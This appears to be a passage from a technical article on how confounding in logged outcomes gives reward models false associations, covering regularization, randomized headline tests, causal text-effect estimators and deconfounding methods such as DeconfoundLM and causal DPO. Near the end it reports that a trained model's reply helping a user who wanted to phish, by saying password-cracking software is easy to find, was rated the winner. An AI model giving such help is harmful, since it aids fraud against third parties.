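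The association behind this increase was tiny. Of the 1,845 pairs with exactly one Monday answer, the Monday answer was preferred in 958, or 52%. The log odds are ln(958/887) = 0.077, compared with 1.30 at the support desk. But the penalty strength was only 0.1, so the formula above multiplies the odds of the greeting by e^0.77, or about 2.2. Starting from 13.7%, that predicts a share of about 26%. The observed share was 21.2%, which is fairly close given that the formula leaves out everything else the model learned.

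It isn't clear that Monday answers do better. If the pairs were independent and the day made no difference, an imbalance at least this large would arise about one time in ten. Either way, the imbalance was in the training data, and that was enough for the model to learn the greeting.

Each pair contains two answers to the same question. This removes differences between questions, such as how many people read them, but not differences between the answers, such as when they were posted or who wrote them.

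### What logged headlines could still teach

Despite these errors, a log can contain a lot of useful information. To measure how much, Loghmani analyzed 17,682 tests from the archive of Upworthy, a news website. In each test, randomly chosen readers saw different versions of a headline, and nothing else varied.

Loghmani trained one set of reward models on 24,842 pairs of headlines for the same story, where the difference in click rates was statistically significant. To imitate an ordinary log, Loghmani kept one randomly chosen headline from each test in the training set and trained other models to predict its click rate. The data for these models never included two headlines for the same story, so a story's appeal could affect both the wording of its headline and the number of clicks.

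Both kinds of model then had to pick the better headline in held-out pairs from the randomized tests. The models trained on randomized comparisons reached an AUC of 0.82, and those trained on single headlines reached 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

The gap shows the value of randomized comparisons, but the lower score is also encouraging for companies that have only a log. It is well above chance. The models that achieved it beat guessing, which scores 0.5, by three quarters as much as the other models did, with only about 26% as many training headlines. The smaller amount of data may explain some of the gap, in which case confounding lowered the score by less than the gap suggests.

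Training on a real log could give worse results, however. Loghmani chose at random which headline to keep, whereas an editor would have published the one that seemed best for the story and its readers. The imitation log therefore lacks the confounding created by such choices, which support agents make in every chat.

### Why validation data choose the wrong setting

Developers often limit overfitting with regularization, a penalty on large weights in the reward model. They try several penalty strengths and keep the one whose model predicts best on validation data held back from training. When the validation data come from the same confounded log, this procedure favors strengths that preserve the false association.

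On new random pairs from the same support desk, the false weight of 1.30 gives an average loss of 0.60, while the correct weight of 0 gives 0.69. A developer who chose between them by validation loss would therefore reject the correct weight.

Loghmani found the same conflict in the Upworthy data. For the largest model, a regularization strength of 18,000 best predicted click rates on validation headlines, but 50,000 was best for ranking headlines in the randomized tests. Click rates also varied from month to month, and moderate regularization made the model's predictions follow this variation more closely. Stronger regularization weakened that link, and the model did best on the randomized tests only after the link had weakened. Some of the monthly variation may reflect real effects of wording, since changes in editorial staff could have affected headline quality.

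Earlier work on simpler models suggests the same. *Causal Regularization* (2019) found that cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, selects too little regularization for estimating causal effects. *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022) proves for one family of models that stronger confounding calls for stronger regularization. But it also describes situations where the causal signal is stronger than the statistical one and the best regularization can be weaker than validation suggests. One example would be a useful sentence that agents save for their worst cases, because confounding hides part of its benefit and regularization would shrink the rest.

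Increasing regularization is a crude remedy because it reduces the weights on true and false associations alike. A company needs some randomized comparisons to find out which regularization strength works best.

### More data and larger models

A larger log makes the estimate of w more precise without moving it toward the correct value. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the support desk if the log grew and all its proportions stayed the same.

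| Chats in the log | Estimate of w | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.30 | −0.12 to 2.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.02 to 1.59 |
| 100,000 | 1.30 | 1.27 to 1.33 |

With 40 chats, the interval is wide enough to include the correct value of 0. With 1,000 it excludes 0, and with 100,000 the company would be confident of the wrong answer to within 0.03. The interval only describes how much w would vary between logs collected in the same way, and every such log has the same confounding. Counting pairs instead of chats can make the estimate look even more certain than it is. The 1,000 chats yield 210,000 possible pairs of a resolved and an unresolved chat, but these contain no more information than the chats themselves.

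Survey researchers call a similar problem the Big Data Paradox, although it is caused by a biased sample rather than a confounder. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 and an average error of 37%, while the smaller had a median sample of 2,700 and an average error of 14%.

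*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for direct preference optimization. The proof uses a simplified language model whose scores are weighted sums of features, some of which determine the quality of a reply while others are only correlated with it. An irrelevant feature generally gains weight if it is more common in preferred replies or correlated with a feature that matters. More data of the same kind removes random error but leaves this weight unchanged. The weight does harm when the correlation changes after training, for example if a support desk starts using the phrase in hard chats.

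Their experiments show the same pattern in models that the proof does not cover. A neural network trained on such pairs was right only about 25% of the time when the researchers reversed the correlation, and more training data did not help. They also trained a language model to choose between invented hotels whose quality depended on features such as price and distance. Irrelevant details, such as lobby size, were correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the correlation was suppressed and 64% when it was reversed.

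Larger models can help when the reward model relies on an easy feature because it has not yet learned a harder one. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, labeled by users' votes. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won but only 57% of pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Accuracy on the second group then improved steadily without falling on the first. Larger models and more training both made the scores depend less on length and formatting.

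Length and formatting were more strongly correlated with the models' choices than with the votes. If voters favored long answers for reasons unrelated to quality, a model that matched their votes perfectly would have the same bias. More training can remove a model's excess reliance on length, but it can't identify which part of the remaining correlation is causal.

The Upworthy results also suggest that increasing model size alone does not close the gap between training on randomized pairs and training on the imitation log. Larger models ranked headlines better with both kinds of training, but the gap stayed about the same. They also needed stronger regularization, and when its strength was fixed, results eventually got worse as size increased. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research on other machine-learning systems in which bias amplification varied with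 model capacity and did not steadily rise or fall as the dataset grew.

Adding ties to the training data can reduce the false weight. Ties are pairs of equally good replies that differ only in irrelevant features, and Moya and colleagues pick the winner of each at random. At the support desk, adding one tie for every informative pair would lower w from 1.30 to 0.59. In the hotel experiment, ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87% and left accuracy on ordinary data at 92%.

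The choice of ties also matters. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) selected the ties on which an already trained model scored the two replies most differently. In a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random.

But whoever creates a tie has to know that the two replies are equally good. The researchers knew this because they had decided which hotel features mattered. A company that used ties for "happy to help" would be assuming that the phrase has no effect. If the phrase did help customers, the ties would reduce the credit it deserves along with any false credit.

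## What it means to measure the effect of a phrase

To correct the score of "happy to help", a company needs to know how much the phrase helps customers. It also has to define the phrase's effect, because agents rarely change one phrase and nothing else. An agent who opens with "happy to help" may also write a longer message, sound more relaxed and promise more. A comparison of logged messages with and without the phrase includes the effects of these other differences.

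### Three effects of one greeting

Suppose a fifth support desk assigns finished replies to customers at random, so neither the customer nor the agent can cause confounding. Some replies open with a warm greeting, and some promise an answer within the hour. The table shows how many chats each kind of reply resolves.

| | Without the promise | With the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Without the greeting | 60% | 70% |
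| With the greeting | 62% | 72% |

The promise appears in 80% of the replies that have the greeting and 30% of those that don't. Replies with the greeting therefore resolve 70% of chats, and the others resolve 63%. Sending one kind of reply instead of the other does cause this 7-point gap, but most of it comes from the promise. Adding only the greeting to a reply raises the resolution rate by 2 points. Replacing a reply that has neither element with one that has both raises it by 12.

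*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) calls the 7-point figure a natural effect and the 2-point figure an isolated effect. It divides each text into the part under study, a, which is 1 or 0, and the remaining wording, b. The isolated effect is the average of Y(1, b) − Y(0, b), using the same collection of b for both terms.

A phrase's isolated effect can depend on the collection of replies used to measure it. If the greeting added 4 points to replies with the promise and nothing to the others, its isolated effect would be 3.2 points among replies that have the greeting and 1.2 points among those that don't.

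A company could therefore study three different changes:

- *Adding a fixed phrase* is the easiest to specify. But the phrase won't fit every reply, and the result may not hold for a paraphrase.
- *Changing a property*, such as politeness, covers many wordings. Agents can be polite by thanking, apologizing or softening a request, and each may affect customers differently. It is also hard to hold the rest of the message fixed, since politeness usually takes extra words.
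- *Replacing a whole reply* avoids having to decide which words did the work, but few whole replies occur often enough to study one by one.

A reward model scores complete replies, so it should estimate the effect of the whole reply. Its ideal score for a reply x after a conversation h is E[Y(x) | h], the average outcome if the agent sent x at that point. If these scores are correct, the company can find the isolated effect of a phrase by scoring a reply with and without it and subtracting. Working from isolated effects to the score of a whole reply is harder, because the effects add up to that score only if the parts of the reply don't change each other's effects.

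Measuring a phrase's effect in isolation is still a useful check, because training can separate phrases that usually appear together. A reward model that attributed all 7 points to the greeting would encourage a language model to add it to replies that contain no promise, where its effect is only 2 points.

### What the writer means and what the reader sees

In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) define the effect of a linguistic property by comparing what happens when writers are told to use it with what happens when they are told not to. In their main example, customers write complaints to a company, and the effect of politeness is the difference in average outcome between telling every customer to be polite and telling every customer not to be.

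But the reader decides how to respond, and can only go by the politeness that comes across. Pryzant and colleagues therefore start from the reader's side. Let T be 1 if the reader perceives the complaint as polite and 0 if not, and let Z be everything else in the text that the reader uses. The effect is then

E[ E[Y | T = 1, Z] − E[Y | T = 0, Z] ]

where the outer average runs over all the texts. This is the same kind of adjustment that removed the effect of difficulty at the first support desk, with the rest of the text now taking the place of difficulty. It equals the effect of the instruction under three assumptions:

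- The text contains everything that affects both the perceived politeness and the outcome.
- Readers perceive politeness exactly when writers intend it.
- The rest of the text never settles whether a reader will perceive politeness, which is the overlap condition.

The first two conditions are hard to meet in a support log. An agent's message doesn't fully show how hard the problem was or how the customer felt, so the company would also have to adjust for the earlier conversation, and even that may leave something out. And a customer who has waited an hour may take "thank you for your patience" as an insult.

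### Errors in measuring the property

Nobody records how polite each message seemed to its reader. Researchers use a classifier or a word list instead, and both make mistakes. Pryzant and colleagues work out what these mistakes do to the estimate. Among texts with the same Z, let ε₀ be the share of those labeled polite that are not, and ε₁ the share of those labeled impolite that are in fact polite. The estimate then equals the average of

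(true effect at Z) × (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)

If the error shares are 0.1 and 0.2 everywhere, a true effect of 10 points is measured as 7. The errors shrink the measured effect but don't reverse it, as long as the classifier does better than chance and politeness either helps everywhere or hurts everywhere.

The second condition is a strong assumption for customer service. Suppose politeness adds 10 points in half of the chats and subtracts 6 points in the other half, where angry customers want a quick answer. The true average effect is +2 points. If the error shares add up to 0.5 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, the estimate is −0.2, which has the wrong sign.

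TextCause has two stages. It first trains a classifier on labels from a word list and uses the classifier to find texts that have the property but none of the listed words. It then fine-tunes a small language model to predict the outcome of each text with and without the property, and averages the difference between the two predictions across texts.

The test of TextCause used 17,000 Amazon music reviews and simulated whether each one led to a click, so the true effect of a positive review was known. Across eight settings, TextCause's estimates were off by an average of 0.37 percentage points, while a simple comparison of labeled reviews was off by 3.58. Used alone, TextCause's two stages had average errors of 2.51 and 2.39 points.

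In a harder test, the researchers arranged the confounding so that positive reviews seemed to raise clicks by 6.3 points when they actually lowered them by 15. TextCause estimated an effect of 0.5 points, with a standard error of 1.3. It removed most of the false benefit but would have left a company thinking that a harmful property made no difference. All the methods became unreliable when the labels were less than 80% accurate.

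Pryzant and colleagues then studied real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards them to the companies concerned. Polite complaints were 3.0 percentage points more likely to get a response within 15 days. After both stages of TextCause, the estimated effect of politeness was 10.3 points, but the true effect is unknown.

### When the text gives the property away

The overlap condition looks impossible to meet if the company adjusts for the whole message. Messages with the same text are either all polite or all impolite, so the propensity is always 0 or 1, and no polite message has an impolite match to compare it with.

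Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, call the overlap violation apparent because it comes from adjusting for too much of the text. Wording that only indicates politeness, and does not otherwise help predict how the customer will react, is not a confounder, so the adjustment can safely leave it out.

The method first trains a language model to predict each text's outcome both with and without the property. It then discards the text and keeps only the two predictions. Many polite and impolite messages can have nearly the same pair of predictions, so the propensity given the pair can be well away from 0 and 1. Finally, it combines the predictions and propensities in a doubly robust estimator, which is correct if either the predictions or the propensities are correct.

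This can't make up for overlap that is really missing from the log, for example because every polite message also contained a refund offer. But the method can expose the problem, because the estimated propensities would be near 0 or 1 if the predictions were good.

Gui and Veitch tested the method on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, comparing it with a simpler method that uses only the outcome predictions. The new method had less bias in seven of eight settings. The methods differed more in how reliable their confidence intervals were. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time. The simpler method's intervals contained it between 0% and 2% of the time, and the new method's between 57% and 87%, so a company relying on the new method's intervals would still be overconfident.

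Gui and Veitch also repeated the study of financial complaints. In their simple comparison, polite complaints were 3.8 points less likely to get a timely response, while Pryzant and colleagues had found them 3.0 points more likely. After adjustment, Gui and Veitch estimated a benefit of 20.0 points, with an interval from 17.1 to 22.9, about twice the earlier estimate. Both studies conclude that politeness helps, but their estimates differ by much more than the interval suggests.

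### How much wording to adjust for

The analyst must also choose how to represent the rest of a message, and Lin and colleagues show that this choice involves a trade-off. A crude summary, such as word counts for ten categories, leaves out wording that affects the outcome. A more detailed one, such as the hundreds of numbers a language model uses to encode a sentence, leaves out less but makes the phrase easier to predict, which weakens overlap.

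Weak overlap is a problem because estimators of this kind weight each message by the inverse of its propensity, so the result can depend on a few unusual messages. A message with the phrase gets a weight of 2 if its propensity is 0.5 and a weight of 100 if its propensity is 0.01.

Lin and colleagues put both problems into one limit on the bias from omitted wording:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ² is the average squared error of the outcome predictions, and ν² is the average squared weight, which grows as overlap gets worse. The researcher has to choose C_Y and C_D, which express how much the omitted wording could add to the outcome predictions and to the weights. The robustness value is the size of the estimated effect divided by σν. If C_Y × C_D is smaller than this value, the omitted wording can't have reversed the sign of the estimate.

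In a test with simulated outcomes, adjusting for more word categories brought the estimates closer to the truth, and the gain in prediction outweighed the loss of overlap. A second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial had measured the difference in effect. One detailed sentence encoding had very poor overlap, and its estimate fell outside the trial's confidence interval. Compressing the encoding to 200 numbers brought the estimate inside that interval. But all the intervals from the Reddit data were wide enough to include both zero and the trial's result, so the test provides little evidence about which representation is best.

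The framework also assumes that the text contains all the confounding, which is reasonable when researchers assign texts to readers at random. In a support log, even a high robustness value would not rule out confounding by a customer's unrecorded patience.

### Headlines, donations and loans

*Words That Matter*, by Lemaire, Yin and Netzer, applies these ideas to marketing. It draws partly on the Upworthy archive of randomized headline tests. Two headlines in the same test differed by 17.67 words on average, so the tests show which headline got more clicks but not which of its words were responsible.

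Their method fine-tunes a language model to keep the wording that predicts both the outcome and the presence of the words under study, then uses a doubly robust estimator. With simulated clicks and a true effect of 1, its estimates were between 0.9 and 1.1 however strong the confounding was. A simple comparison gave more than 2 when the confounding was strongest.

With real clicks, the true effect of a word is unknown, so estimates can't be checked against it. Lemaire and colleagues show that their estimates agree closely with the raw difference in clicks when only one word changes, the one case where the raw difference isolates that word's effect. As more words change, the raw differences vary widely while their estimates stay stable, but this is weaker evidence than the agreement because a wrong estimate can also be stable. They also compared the estimated effects of 43 kinds of words with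 findings from earlier studies. The correlation was 0.33 for their method and 0.08 for the simple comparison, so their method matched the earlier findings better, but only loosely.

They then studied requests for school donations and personal loans, where nobody had randomized the text. The table gives the estimated change in the chance of funding, in percentage points.

| | Simple comparison | After adjusting for text |
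|---|---|---|
| Thanking in advance, donations | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| "You" words, donations | +0.7 | +3.4 |
| Thanking in advance, loans | −2.4 | +9.5 |
| "You" words, loans | −1.0 | +21.7 |

A company that trained on the raw loan outcomes would have taught its model to avoid expressing thanks, which this analysis suggests is helpful. But the estimated effect of including a word like "you" somewhere in a loan request, 21.7 points, is very large, and some confounding may remain. Regression on a standard sentence encoding put the same effect at 0.8 points. In the headlines, "you" words appeared to lower the click rate by 0.07 percentage points, from an average of about 1%, so even a correct estimate from one setting may not apply in another.

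### "I", "we" and "you" in customer service

*(I'm) Happy to Help (You)* (Packard, Moore and McFerran, 2018), a study of customer service, found a benefit from "I" but none from "you", although Lemaire and colleagues cite it as further evidence that "you" helps. The study is especially useful here because it combines company records with randomized experiments.

Customer service convention favors "we" and "you". The researchers emailed 40 large online retailers, and every reply contained "we", while 45% contained "I". When they showed customer service managers two versions of a reply, 92% preferred "we are happy to help" to "I am happy to help".

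The records came from an online retailer of entertainment and information products, which linked 1,277 email exchanges from 2004 to customers' purchases. A 10% increase in the use of "I" in the agent's reply went with a 0.8% increase in the customer's purchases over the following 90 days. Purchases did not vary significantly with the use of "we" or "you".

Packard and colleagues say that they can't establish causation from these records. They controlled for earlier purchases and, in a further analysis, for the topic, the customer's emotional words, any compensation and whether the problem seemed resolved. They don't list the agent who wrote the reply as a control, and good agents may say "I" more. Agents may also write "I" when they can do something for the customer ("I have sent a replacement") and "we" when they are refusing ("we do not ship abroad").

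In the University of Alberta's *There's no 'I' in team but there is in sales* (2018), Moore explains that the team noticed the pronoun pattern while searching the emails for any language linked to sales. A search through many kinds of words will turn up some links by chance, so the hypothesis needed a test on new data.

In the first experiment, 211 students imagined being customers and read real replies from six of the retailers, either as written or with "I" in place of "we" wherever the meaning allowed. On a seven-point scale, the change raised average satisfaction from 4.48 to 5.32 and the intention to buy from 4.40 to 5.07. Everything else in each reply stayed the same, so these differences measure the effect of the pronoun alone, averaged over the six replies.

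Another experiment added a version with no pronouns, such as "Happy to help!" Satisfaction and intentions together averaged 5.19 with "I", 4.38 with no pronoun and 4.01 with "we". The last two did not differ significantly, which suggests "I" helps rather than that "we" hurts. Participants also thought an agent who wrote "I" cared more and was doing more for them. In a third experiment, "I" no longer had an advantage when participants were told that the salesperson already understood them and went out of her way to help.

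The effect of "you" depended on its place in the sentence. Among 451 participants, replies that treated the customer as the person receiving help ("your account can be looked into") scored 4.88, not significantly different from the 4.70 for replies without "you". Replies that gave the customer the work ("you can look into the account") scored 4.41. A label that counts only the word "you" would combine these two uses, and the word's apparent effect would depend on how often agents used each.

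The experiments show that "I" can change how people judge a reply, but the participants were imagining a purchase and spent no money. The records contain real purchases, but the choice of pronoun was not randomized. Packard and colleagues estimate that replacing "we" with "I" could raise revenue by up to 7%, assuming that the whole association in the records is causal. The experiments make some effect plausible but don't support that number.

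### Asking a reward model what it responds to

Measuring a phrase's effect on a reward model is much easier than measuring its effect on customers, because the model can score as many versions of a reply as the company likes, while a customer receives only one. To measure the effect of a fixed phrase, the company can delete it and compare the scores. Measuring the effect of a property such as politeness requires a rewritten reply that differs only in that property.

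Language models can rewrite a text to change one property, but they also make changes nobody asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos while changing an unrelated property. If we then compare the original with the rewrite, we attribute the effect of better spelling to that property.

One solution is to rewrite the reply twice. To measure the effect of politeness in a polite reply, the method generates an impolite version, then rewrites that version to be polite. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original. Rewriting also corrects spelling, but because both versions have been corrected, this doesn't affect the comparison.

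Reber and colleagues tested this with a property that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across all the reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the other estimates moved further from zero.

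The proof that the method works assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score separately from everything else. The first assumption can easily fail. If a model lengthens replies when making them more polite and shortens them when making them less polite, the two rewrites differ in length, and the estimate still combines the effect of length with the effect of politeness.

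The method also showed that simple comparisons had greatly overstated how much several leading reward models respond to length. One of these models was designed to correct another's biases, including a bias toward length. The double rewrites suggest that it reduced the length bias less than simple comparisons indicate, and that it may have begun to penalize complexity.

A rewriting test measures how much a phrase changes the reward model's score, not how it affects customers. At the first support desk, a perfect rewriting test would correctly show that the phrase raises the score by 1.30 points, even though it does nothing for customers. The same test would show no effect for a helpful sentence that the reward model had never learned to score higher.

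The test also doesn't show how a language model trained on those scores will behave, as Reber and colleagues point out. But rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs only about $60, and a company can use the test to find which phrases most affect its reward model's scores and are therefore most worth measuring for their effect on customers.

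## Adjusting the reward for measured confounders

At the first hypothetical support desk, a phrase with no effect gained a weight of 1.30 in the reward model because agents used it mostly in easy chats. If the log records which chats were easy, the company can correct for this before training by changing which chats it pairs, how much each chat counts, or what outcome it assigns to each chat.

### Pairing chats of equal difficulty

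The simplest correction is to pair each resolved chat only with unresolved chats of the same difficulty. Among easy chats, the phrase appears in 80% of both the resolved (432 of 540) and the unresolved (48 of 60). Among hard chats, it appears in 25% of both the resolved and the unresolved. In pairs where only one chat contains the phrase, that chat is therefore the resolved one exactly half the time, and training sets the phrase's weight to ln 1 = 0.

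Matching leaves 32,400 easy pairs and 38,400 hard ones, about a third as many as random pairing offers. It also overrepresents hard chats, which are 40% of the log but supply 54% of the matched pairs, because each pair must include a failure and agents seldom fail at easy chats. If a phrase helped in easy chats and hurt in hard ones, the harm would have too much influence on the phrase's weight unless the company reweighted the pairs.

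Matching on several variables at once soon becomes impractical. Ten types of issue, five products, four bands of waiting time and two languages make 400 groups. A log of 1,000 chats would have 2.5 chats per group on average, and many groups would contain no unresolved chats.

### Weighting chats by propensity

Propensity weighting keeps every chat but gives more weight to those in which the agent made an unlikely choice about whether to use the phrase. Each chat's weight is 1 divided by the probability that an agent would make the same choice in such a chat.

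| | Chats | Weight | Weighted chats | Of these, resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with the phrase | 480 | 1/0.80 = 1.25 | 600 | 540 |
| Hard, with the phrase | 100 | 1/0.25 = 4 | 400 | 160 |
| Easy, without it | 120 | 1/0.20 = 5 | 600 | 540 |
| Hard, without it | 300 | 1/0.75 = 1.33 | 400 | 160 |

After weighting, each group has 600 easy and 400 hard chats and a resolution rate of 70%. The weighted data used to train the reward model therefore contain no link between the phrase and the outcome.

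The estimates become less precise because a few chats now have large weights. The 580 chats with the phrase give about as much precision as 426 equally weighted ones, and the 420 without it give about as much as 283. These equivalent sample sizes are calculated with a standard formula, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

If agents rarely use a phrase in some kinds of chat, the weights there become very large. The company can then estimate the phrase's effect only in the chats where agents used it. It gives each of those chats a weight of 1 and weights the others by the propensity divided by one minus the propensity, which is 4 for easy chats and 1/3 for hard ones. The chats without the phrase then count as 480 easy and 100 hard, with a resolution rate of 81.4%, the same as for chats with the phrase. Lin and colleagues suggest this narrower average for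 texts with poor overlap. However, it doesn't measure the phrase's effect in chats where agents avoided it, and a newly trained model may start using it there.

Wrong propensities give wrong answers, so analysts often combine them with a model g(X) that predicts the outcome of a chat with the phrase. The doubly robust estimate of E[Y(1)] is the average over all chats of

g(X) + (T / e(X)) × (Y − g(X))

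where e(X) is the propensity. The second term is zero for chats without the phrase. For the others, it uses the model's errors to correct its predictions.

Suppose the company's model wrongly predicts that agents resolve 80% of easy chats and 50% of hard ones, for an average of 68%. With the correct propensities, the second term adds 6 points for the easy chats and subtracts 4 for the hard ones, which gives the correct 70%. If instead the predictions are right but the company sets every propensity to 0.5, the prediction errors average zero within each group, so the estimate is again 70%. If both the predictions and the propensities are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 75.6%.

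The company can estimate the propensity of a single phrase from the log, but estimating the propensity of a complete reply is harder. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, weight each text by the probability that the new model would write it, divided by the probability that a reader was given it in the data. They know the second probability because researchers assigned the texts to readers at random. Nobody knows how likely a human agent was to type a particular message, so the method does not carry over directly to a log of human agents.

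### Subtracting what the circumstances predict

The company can also predict each chat's outcome from its difficulty and use the actual outcome minus the prediction as the label. Agents resolve 90% of easy chats, so a resolved easy chat gets a label of 0.1 and an unresolved one gets −0.9. A resolved hard chat gets 0.6, because agents resolve only 40% of hard chats. The labels average zero both with and without the phrase, so the phrase no longer gets false credit.

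This gives the right answer because the phrase has no effect. Suppose the phrase instead raised the resolution rate by 10 points in every chat, from 80% to 90% in easy ones and from 40% to 50% in hard ones. The average for easy chats would be 88%, which includes most of the phrase's benefit because agents use it in 80% of them. Subtracting the averages would remove part of that benefit, so the difference between chats with and without the phrase would be only 7.0 points.

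Predictions can also be too close to the overall average, because regularization usually pulls them toward it. In the example of the phrase with no effect, the model might predict 80% for easy chats and 55% for hard ones, only half as far from the average as it should. Subtracting these predictions then removes half of the confounding, so the phrase still appears to add 13.5 points.

Double machine learning avoids both errors by predicting the phrase as well as the outcome. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, developed it for cases with many possible confounders. One model predicts the outcome from the circumstances, ℓ(X), and another predicts the propensity, e(X). The estimated effect is

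θ = Σ (T − e(X)) (Y − ℓ(X)) / Σ (T − e(X))²

with both sums over all chats. The formula asks whether chats in which agents used the phrase more than expected also went better than expected. It gives 10 points for the phrase that truly adds 10. For the phrase with no effect it gives zero, even with the overcautious outcome predictions, provided the propensities are right.

If both models are somewhat wrong, the bias in double machine learning depends on the product of their errors. If both models' predictions go only 90% as far from the average as they should, simple subtraction still leaves the useless phrase with 2.7 points of credit, while double machine learning leaves it with 0.4. If the predictions go only half as far as they should, double machine learning leaves 8.7 points, so it needs reasonably good predictions.

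The method also needs cross-fitting. The company splits the log in two, trains the prediction models on one half and applies them to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Without the split, a flexible model can partly memorize the outcomes it is supposed to predict, which distorts the remaining differences. In simulations reported in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), neither cross-fitting nor the formula was reliable without the other.

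All of this still assumes that there is no unmeasured confounding. If difficulty were missing from X, θ would be as wrong as the simple comparison.

### DeconfoundLM

Double machine learning estimates the effect of one phrase, but a reward model has to score complete texts. Loghmani, whose Monday and Upworthy experiments showed how models absorb false associations, proposes a correction called DeconfoundLM for this purpose. It assumes that the outcome is a sum:

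outcome = g(text and other features) + h(confounders) + noise

The company estimates h, subtracts it from each outcome, and trains the reward model on the remainder. For a rental listing, h could be the effect of price on bookings. A simple regression of bookings on price would mix that effect with the effect of the wording that cheap listings tend to use. Loghmani therefore estimates h with an instrument, a variable that shifts the confounder and affects the outcome only through it. The same framework also allows double machine learning.

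The test used sports articles from MIND, a public news dataset. A small language model learned to write headlines, and Loghmani defined a headline's true quality as how positive its sentiment was. The simulated outcome was sentiment plus 0.1 times the topic's popularity, plus noise. Headlines that mentioned East Coast teams had the most popular topics.

In one version, popularity was unrelated to sentiment. In the other, which Loghmani calls entangled, popularity fell by 10.5 points for each additional point of sentiment, as if sad events drew larger audiences. Each additional point of sentiment then adds 1 to the outcome directly, but the accompanying drop in popularity subtracts 1.05. Positive headlines therefore look slightly worse than negative ones, even though quality depends only on sentiment.

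The table gives the average sentiment of 3,000 new headlines after training on each reward.

| Reward | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Entangled |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitating existing headlines) | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Uncorrected outcome | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Popularity added to the reward model's text | 0.802 | 0.494 |
| Popularity added to its final layer | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 |
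| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |

The uncorrected reward also trained the model to mention popular teams. In the first version, 1,190 of its headlines named an East Coast team, compared with 531 of DeconfoundLM's.

Giving the reward model information about popularity helped little in the entangled version, which is surprising because sentiment has its full effect at any fixed level of popularity. Weak overlap may explain this. Loghmani built popularity almost entirely from the team's region and the sentiment, so a reward model could predict outcomes well from popularity and team names without learning to recognize sentiment.

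A later workshop version compares DeconfoundLM with ODIN, a method that separates known biases such as length from the reward. Loghmani reports that DeconfoundLM scored more than 16% higher than ODIN and other methods under entangled confounding. ODIN assumes that the confounder has no real effect on the outcome, which is reasonable for length but not for price.

These results come from favorable conditions, because Loghmani observed the confounder and simulated outcomes that follow the sum the method assumes. The paper also doesn't name the instrument, which would be the hardest part to find in a real log. And the simulation computes popularity from the headline's sentiment. If cheerful wording made a topic less popular, popularity would be a consequence of the headline and not a confounder. Sentiment's total effect would then be −0.05, and the uncorrected reward would be the right one.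 We can't tell from the numbers alone which interpretation is correct.

### Causal Direct Preference Optimization

In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add backdoor adjustment to direct preference optimization. This is the same weighted average over circumstances that gave 70% at the support desk. The name refers to paths in a causal graph that start with an arrow pointing into the treatment, such as the path from phrase to resolution through difficulty.

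They tested the method on two datasets. In HH-RLHF, the confounder is whether annotators were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. In SHP, which contains Reddit replies ranked by votes, it is which of 18 communities the discussion came from. For each of several confounder values, the method adds the value to the prompt as text and calculates the usual loss. It then averages the results. Training takes about twice as long with two values and four times as long with four.

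The first figure in each cell is for ordinary direct preference optimization and the second for the causal version. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly. The win rate is how often a judge model chose the trained model's reply over the dataset's preferred reply.

| Model | SHP accuracy | HH-RLHF accuracy | SHP win rate | HH-RLHF win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6% / 64.5% | 57.4% / 58.2% | 52.7% / 54.5% | 56.5% / 56.8% |
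| TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.5% / 63.7% | 58.2% / 60.2% | 52.8% / 55.0% | 54.7% / 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% / 64.5% | 60.2% / 62.9% | 55.0% / 55.5% | 58.2% / 57.5% |

Most of the gains are small. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points for each figure. With a different judge, the largest model's gain on SHP was much larger, from 48.2% to 62.2%. The judges were asked only which reply was more helpful, even for HH-RLHF prompts meant to test harmlessness. In one example, the causal version won by telling a user who wanted to phish that password-cracking software is easy to find and use.

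Higher accuracy on held-out pairs is also weak evidence that a method has removed confounding, because those pairs come from the same confounded source.

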